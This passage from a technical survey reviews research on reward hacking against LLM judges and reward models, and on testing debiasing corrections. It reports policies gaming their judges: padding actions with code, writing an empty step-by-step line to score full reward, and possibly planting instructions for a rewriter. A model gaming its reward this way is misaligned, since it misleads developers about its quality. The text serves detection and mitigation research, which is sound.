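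Agents can exploit a narrow field too. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports reinforcement learning runs in which an LLM judge checked the text of an agent's actions. The agent learned to fill that text with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong actions. Adding a general style check to the verifier stopped this, so the solution here was to judge style rather than hide it.

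Hiding a model's reasoning can help or hurt a judge that has no reference answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23.2% right. Judges then saw the answers either alone or with the reasoning. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's results.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Correct answers rejected: answer only | Correct answers rejected: with reasoning |
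|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Qwen was much easier to fool when it saw the reasoning. Claude and DeepSeek used the reasoning to find errors, but they also rejected more correct answers. Reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B, made every judge more likely to accept wrong answers. Hiding the reasoning may therefore matter more as a policy improves, but Tu and colleagues did not train a policy on verdicts made with or without it.

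### Limiting and matching length

A length limit can shorten what the judge reads or exclude long responses from training. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested exclusion with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and a learned reward model. Responses still became longer than before training, and in many runs the reward failed to rise. One likely reason for the growth is that responses below the limit could still earn more reward by getting longer.

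Shortening the judge's copy of an answer creates a different problem, because the judge can't give credit for content that was cut. Soumik paired 25 comprehensive answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, and the five judges preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

A related method cuts both responses in a pair to the length of the shorter one. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tried this in DPO training with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the model's benchmark score rose from 12.9 to 24.7. Cutting each response to half its own length raised it only to 17.2, so making the lengths equal seems to matter more than making responses short. However, the method shortens the training pairs after the winners were picked, so it does not test a judge that reads shortened responses.

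Length matching leaves a model's response whole and has the judge compare it with a reference response from the same length range. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, designed the method for evaluation, and apparently no one has tested it in training.

In training, matching responses by length could remove useful comparisons along with the bias. Suppose a group has four excellent short responses and four mediocre long ones, and the judge compares responses only within each set. The best long response wins all three of its comparisons, so it earns the same reward as the best short one. A response's length now also affects which responses it is compared with, breaking the assumption that the training code sets presentation variables independently. A policy could gain by writing at whatever length has the weakest competition. The same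 could happen with a fixed reference answer for each length range if some references were worse than others.

### Rewriting in a uniform style

Rewriting an answer can remove its tone, formatting and padding in one step, but a judge can still recognise and favour the content. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) studied judges comparing their own wrong answers with another model's correct ones. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it. But when the judge first paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers had the judge's style, self-preference increased.

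Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles matched, judges favoured the answer they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng did not test a neutral style, which might have worked better. But changing the style cannot remove a preference for particular opinions, so a policy could still learn to state those opinions.

Rewriting a response can preserve the information needed to judge it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which measures how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, found in another static test that the models' preferences persisted when the responses were paraphrased.

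### The rephrasing experiment

In the closest evidence from a trained policy, 43% of the policy's reward gain disappeared when its responses were rephrased. Gupta and Joshi cite this result in their October 2026 survey. It comes from *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), a study of process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model for the reward. They then rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from another year, keeping the mathematical content, and scored them again.

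| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The remaining 57% probably does not reflect better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%. Rephrasing changed the wording but kept whatever else the reward model overscored, perhaps the elaborate but flawed reasoning that Tiwari and colleagues describe.

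Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the solutions after training, so the experiment does not show what a policy would learn if it were trained on rewards for rephrased text. Such a policy would not be rewarded for the wording that rephrasing removes, but it could still learn whatever rephrasing leaves in. The 43% is also specific to this policy and reward model. The paper does not report scores for rephrased solutions from before training, which would show how much rephrasing lowers the reward by itself.

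A static test would have missed the problem, because rephrasing a fixed set of ordinary solutions changed the reward from a larger Skywork model by only −0.02 on average. The two models differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the policy learned wording that affected the reward far more than the wording of ordinary solutions does.

Rephrasing would probably not have helped at all with another reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This model penalises wrong steps, and Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its worst step. The policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes, and a rephrased version would contain none either. The policy's reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates while its accuracy fell to zero.

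### What removal costs

Some of what these edits remove can make a response better. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues analysed about 50,000 human comparisons and found lists in 38.8% of the preferred responses and 31.7% of the others. This is only a correlation, but lists can make instructions easier to follow, and some users ask for a table. A judge that reads stripped text cannot tell whether the policy provided the table. It also cannot penalise broken formatting, so the policy's formatting can get worse without lowering its reward. A developer could use a program to check the original response for any requested format and have the judge assess the stripped text.

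Answer extraction gives full reward to a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that this counts as a false positive if the developer wants to reward valid reasoning. Extraction and matching can also reject correct answers. In an audit they cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers were tested on the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Extraction can create a formatting preference too. In another study, policies learned to put their answers in a LaTeX box because the checker looked for one.

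A rewriter can add errors or correct them, and both distort the reward. Suppose a correct solution earns 1.0 and the same solution with an arithmetic error earns 0.6. If the rewriter fixes the error half the time, the flawed solution earns 0.8 on average, which halves the policy's incentive to avoid the error. A policy might also learn to leave gaps that the rewriter reliably fills. The developer would then deploy a policy whose unedited answers were worse than its training reward indicated.

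Checks on the rewriter can catch some of this. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) uses a prompt to rewrite two answers in one shared style. The prompt includes questions on whether the two results are identical outside the marked answers and whether the rewriter added any style of its own. This is easier with short answers than with essays, where style and content are harder to separate.

The policy may also learn to influence the rewriter, which reads everything the policy writes. A response could include an instruction to keep a sentence word for word, or use phrasing that the rewriter tends to preserve. If the judge favours that phrasing, the bias is controllable again. None of the experiments above trained a policy with a rewriter between it and the judge, so nobody knows how quickly a policy would find such phrasing.

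## Testing a debiased judge before and during training

Lamparth and colleagues proved the result mentioned at the start, that a fixed set of responses is not always enough to distinguish a successful correction from a failed one. Their second theorem shows that measurements on the optimised policies can distinguish the two.

### What a fixed test can and cannot establish

The proofs compare two policies that start from the same reference model. One policy, π, is the optimum of the KL problem with the original reward, and the other, π′, is the optimum with the corrected reward. Two quantities describe the effect of the correction:

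Δ_j = E_π′[φ_j] − E_π[φ_j]

ΔJ = E_π′[R] − E_π[R]

Here φ_j is the value of feature j in a response, R is the true reward, and E is the average over responses from the policy in its subscript. Δ_j is the change in the average value of feature j, and ΔJ is the change in average true reward. The classification uses Δ_j only for features that deserve no reward and that the correction does not target.

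| True quality | No untargeted feature changes | An untargeted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises (ΔJ > 0) | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same (ΔJ = 0) | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls (ΔJ < 0) | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Theorem 3.9 shows that, for any β, a correction can lead to success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection depending only on the starting policy. The judge, correction, true reward, features and test set are the same in all four cases. If r and r′ are the original and corrected rewards, the joint distribution of (r, r′, R, φ) on the audit distribution is therefore the same as well, and so is any benchmark score calculated from it, even if the benchmark uses R.

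A version of the proof shows how this happens. Let φ₁ be length, φ₂ stated confidence and φ₃ accuracy, each measured in standard deviations. Only accuracy deserves reward, so R = φ₃, but the judge's score is r = φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃. The correction removes length, which leaves r′ = φ₂ + φ₃. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set. In the starting policy's responses they follow a joint normal distribution, in which length has correlation ρ₂ with confidence and ρ₃ with accuracy. The earlier formula for the effect of a length correction, with g = 1, then gives

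Δ₂ = −ρ₂/β and ΔJ = −ρ₃/β

With β = 0.5, the same correction has these effects:

| Starting policy | ρ₂ | ρ₃ | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | Success with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +1 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

Removing the length bonus helps policy A, whose longer answers tend to be less accurate, but hurts policy D, whose longer answers tend to be more accurate. The test set contains no information about these correlations, and more responses of the same kind would not add any.

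The theorem shows that a fixed test can mislead, but not how often it does. The proof also requires the test responses to come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If they come from the starting policy and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate ΔJ and Δ_j without training by weighting each response by exp(r/β) and then by exp(r′/β). These estimates are poor for rare features. In the earlier example, where a phrase goes from one response in a thousand to 96%, a sample of 1,000 responses would contain the phrase about once.

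There is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest PPO policy.

Tests based on rankings also do not detect changes in the scale of the scores, which can alter the policy under the KL formula. GRPO cancels a uniform change of scale when it divides by the standard deviation, so scale changes matter most for methods that use the raw reward.

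### What measurements on the policies add

According to Theorem 3.10, a developer can identify the outcome correctly by measuring true quality and the listed features in responses from both π and π′. The proof is short because the classification uses these same quantities. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure.

The formal assumptions are mild:

- The rewards and features have finite limits on the starting policy's responses.
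- No feature duplicates a combination of the others, which means that the matrix E[φφᵀ] on the audit distribution is positive definite.
- Each feature can vary while the others stay the same. This is only roughly true of some pairs, since a very short response has no room for many bullet points.

Lamparth and colleagues also assume that each response to a prompt has a fixed reward. A response's win rate within its group depends on the other responses too, so their theorems apply less directly to pairwise judging unless the comparison response is fixed.

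The practical requirements are harder to meet, because the developer needs a trustworthy measure of true quality and a list of features that deserve no reward. A feature missing from the list can change without affecting the classification, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel". The method also compares averages, which may not move if training makes half the responses more confident and the other half less so.

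None of the 30 surveyed mitigation studies met this standard. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, although in two of those the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another twelve measured an improvement in an optimised policy but did not report the untargeted features needed to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 did not measure how true quality changed in an optimised policy. None of the 30 measured the policy's stated confidence, which rose in the length-penalty experiment. Some of these corrections may well have worked, but the published results are not enough to confirm it.

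### A test procedure

The two theorems and the earlier experiments suggest the following order of work:

1. **Sort the judge's biases by who sets the feature.** If the training code sets it, as with response order, check that the code does so independently of the response. If the response can change it, even partly, add it to the list of features to measure.
2. **Measure how often the starting policy produces each feature.** Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for this, about 5% of the number in one of their training runs. The developer can then calculate each feature's exposure to predict the first exploit. A feature absent from 4,000 independent samples could still appear in up to about one response in 1,300, at 95% confidence.
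3. **Choose the quality measure and the untargeted features before training.** Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. The quality measure should not use the same instructions or rubric as the training judge.
4. **Run best-of-N or short training with and without the correction.** Both runs need the same starting policy, prompts and settings, and training needs several random seeds. Best-of-N is cheaper but can miss rare features. One that appears in a thousandth of responses is present in only 6% of groups of 64.
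5. **Repeat the comparison with a starting policy from another model family.** Theorem 3.9 shows that changing the starting policy can be enough to change the outcome.

If the correction was fitted to data, the developer should also fit it to a second dataset and repeat the test. In a simulation with a curved length bonus, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average length in the fitting data. The estimated bias changed sign, and the correction went from improving true reward by 0.14 to reducing it by 0.10.

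### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A developer adds a warning about length to a judge's prompt and trains two policies, each with and without the warning. The last column gives a 95% margin of error for the change in each measure.

| Measure | Policy 1, without | Policy 1, with | Policy 2, without | Policy 2, with | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on a fixed test | 78% | 84% | 78% | 84% | – |
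| Average length in tokens | 410 | 290 | 380 | 275 | ±15 |
| Responses with flattery | 12% | 13% | 14% | 15% | ±3 points |
| Responses that state a guess as fact | 20% | 21% | 18% | 31% | ±4 points |
| Gold score out of 100 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 60.0 | 57.8 | ±1.2 |

For policy 1, the gold score rises by 2.5, more than the margin of error, and neither untargeted feature changes by more than its margin. Judging by these features, the warning is a success. For policy 2, the gold score falls by 2.2 and stated guesses rise by 13 points, so the result is harmful substitution. Someone relying on only the fixed test and the length measurements would have approved the warning for both policies.

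With ten independent features and a 95% margin of error for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms because they would rather not miss a real substitution. Their definition also counts a change in either direction as a side effect, even a fall in flattery that the developer might welcome.

### Measuring the gap between proxy and gold reward

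The classification is only as accurate as the gold score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues, uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as gold judges. The panel and the training judge graded the same responses with the same rubric and weights, so any gap between the proxy and gold rewards came from differences between the judges.

They also measured how much of what the policy had just learned was exploitation. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge accepted but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. If the newly accepted criteria have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a total weight of 13, the rate is 65%.

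The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a weaker and a stronger training judge. They measured each judge's agreement with the panel's majority on responses from before training.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
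| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the proxy reward kept rising after the gold reward had levelled off. Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, support the panel's verdict. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last check. Exploitation rose about as much in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as in the smaller one. However, the researchers ran each setting only once.

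The judge wrongly credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, implied the required point without stating it, or made a related point instead. These three kinds of error were about equally common. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

Using the same rubric for both rewards isolates judge errors but misses anything the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also asked the panel to compare responses without the rubric, and the panel preferred the original model, as described earlier. Overall quality judged without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, fell by 2.26 points on medical questions when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and by 0.95 when GPT-OSS-120B was. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. A gold measure should therefore include at least one evaluation that does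 not use the training rubric.

### When the gold judges share the bias

The gold judges may make the same mistakes as the training judge. Suppose the training judge's score is q + s + b and the gold score is q + s + c, where q is true quality, s is a bias they share, and b and c are their separate biases. The gap between the scores is b − c, which does not include s. A policy that exploits s raises both scores and appears to improve.

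This objection is serious because frontier judges' errors are correlated even across companies, and in the reasoning-judge study a policy's outputs misled both its gold judge and GPT-4.1. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the weaker and stronger training judges fail in the same proportions, which suggests that better judges may have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. Requiring all three panel judges to reject a criterion makes the exploitation rate conservative, but it also allows a mistake by any one of them to hide an exploit.

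Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out shared failures, but they found that each panel judge agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human experts agree with one another. The panel is therefore a reasonable reference for ordinary responses, but its agreement with experts could fall once a policy has learned to exploit a weakness that the panel shares.

They also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the code then calculates how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric:

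gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, and a value near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it had the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the gold reward's peak, and the two had a correlation of at least 0.91. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no useful signal to stop earlier. But Mahmoud and colleagues validated the gap against the same panel, and the gap cannot reveal anything missing from the rubric.

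Combining several kinds of evidence is probably the best protection. Factual questions with known answers can reveal a loss of accuracy, as TriviaQA did in the length-penalty experiment. For essays and advice, people should read samples from late in training, especially those with the highest rewards.

### Searching the training logs

A developer can also look for exploits not on any list. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches a run's logs for the point at which reward hacking began. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and training rewards, without the clean grades or any indication of which bias was planted. The agent compares early and late responses, looks for a pattern that has become more common, measures how often it appears at several training steps, and then examines the period when it began to rise.

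The agent was compared with a fixed monitor on the six CHERRL runs that had led to hacking. The monitor examined three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It also saw the policy's reasoning. The agent and the monitor both used Qwen3.5-plus.

| Run | Range of plausible onsets | Agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |
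| VerInstruct, keywords | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, keywords | 91–95 | 86 | Missed |
| HealthBench, tone | 68–79 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460–466 | 454 | Missed |

The agent detected hacking in all six runs. It placed the onset within the plausible range in four and five or six steps too early in the other two. The fixed monitor missed the hacking in three runs, and giving it the training rewards did not help. Repeated polite closings or a little self-praise can look harmless in a single response, so comparing responses across training steps probably matters more for detection than seeing the rewards.

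Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected hacking in every run with each of the four models tested, but it estimated the onset less accurately. Its estimates missed the plausible ranges by a total of 80 to 329 steps across the six runs, compared with 11 for the specialised agent.

The specialised agent was better at finding when the exploit began than at identifying what it was. On the HealthBench keyword run, it labelled the exploit "length inflation", although its evidence included "feel free", the phrase that the planted bias rewarded. A developer should therefore read the responses the agent cites before choosing a correction.

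The agent costs about five cents per run, so cost is unlikely to prevent anyone from using it. A bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues tested it on completed runs, where it could compare early responses with later ones in which the exploit was obvious. It may detect hacking later when monitoring a run in progress. Each test run also contained one planted bias with visible signs in the text, so a strategy that combines several subtle features could be harder to find. Because all six runs contained hacking, the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without hacking.
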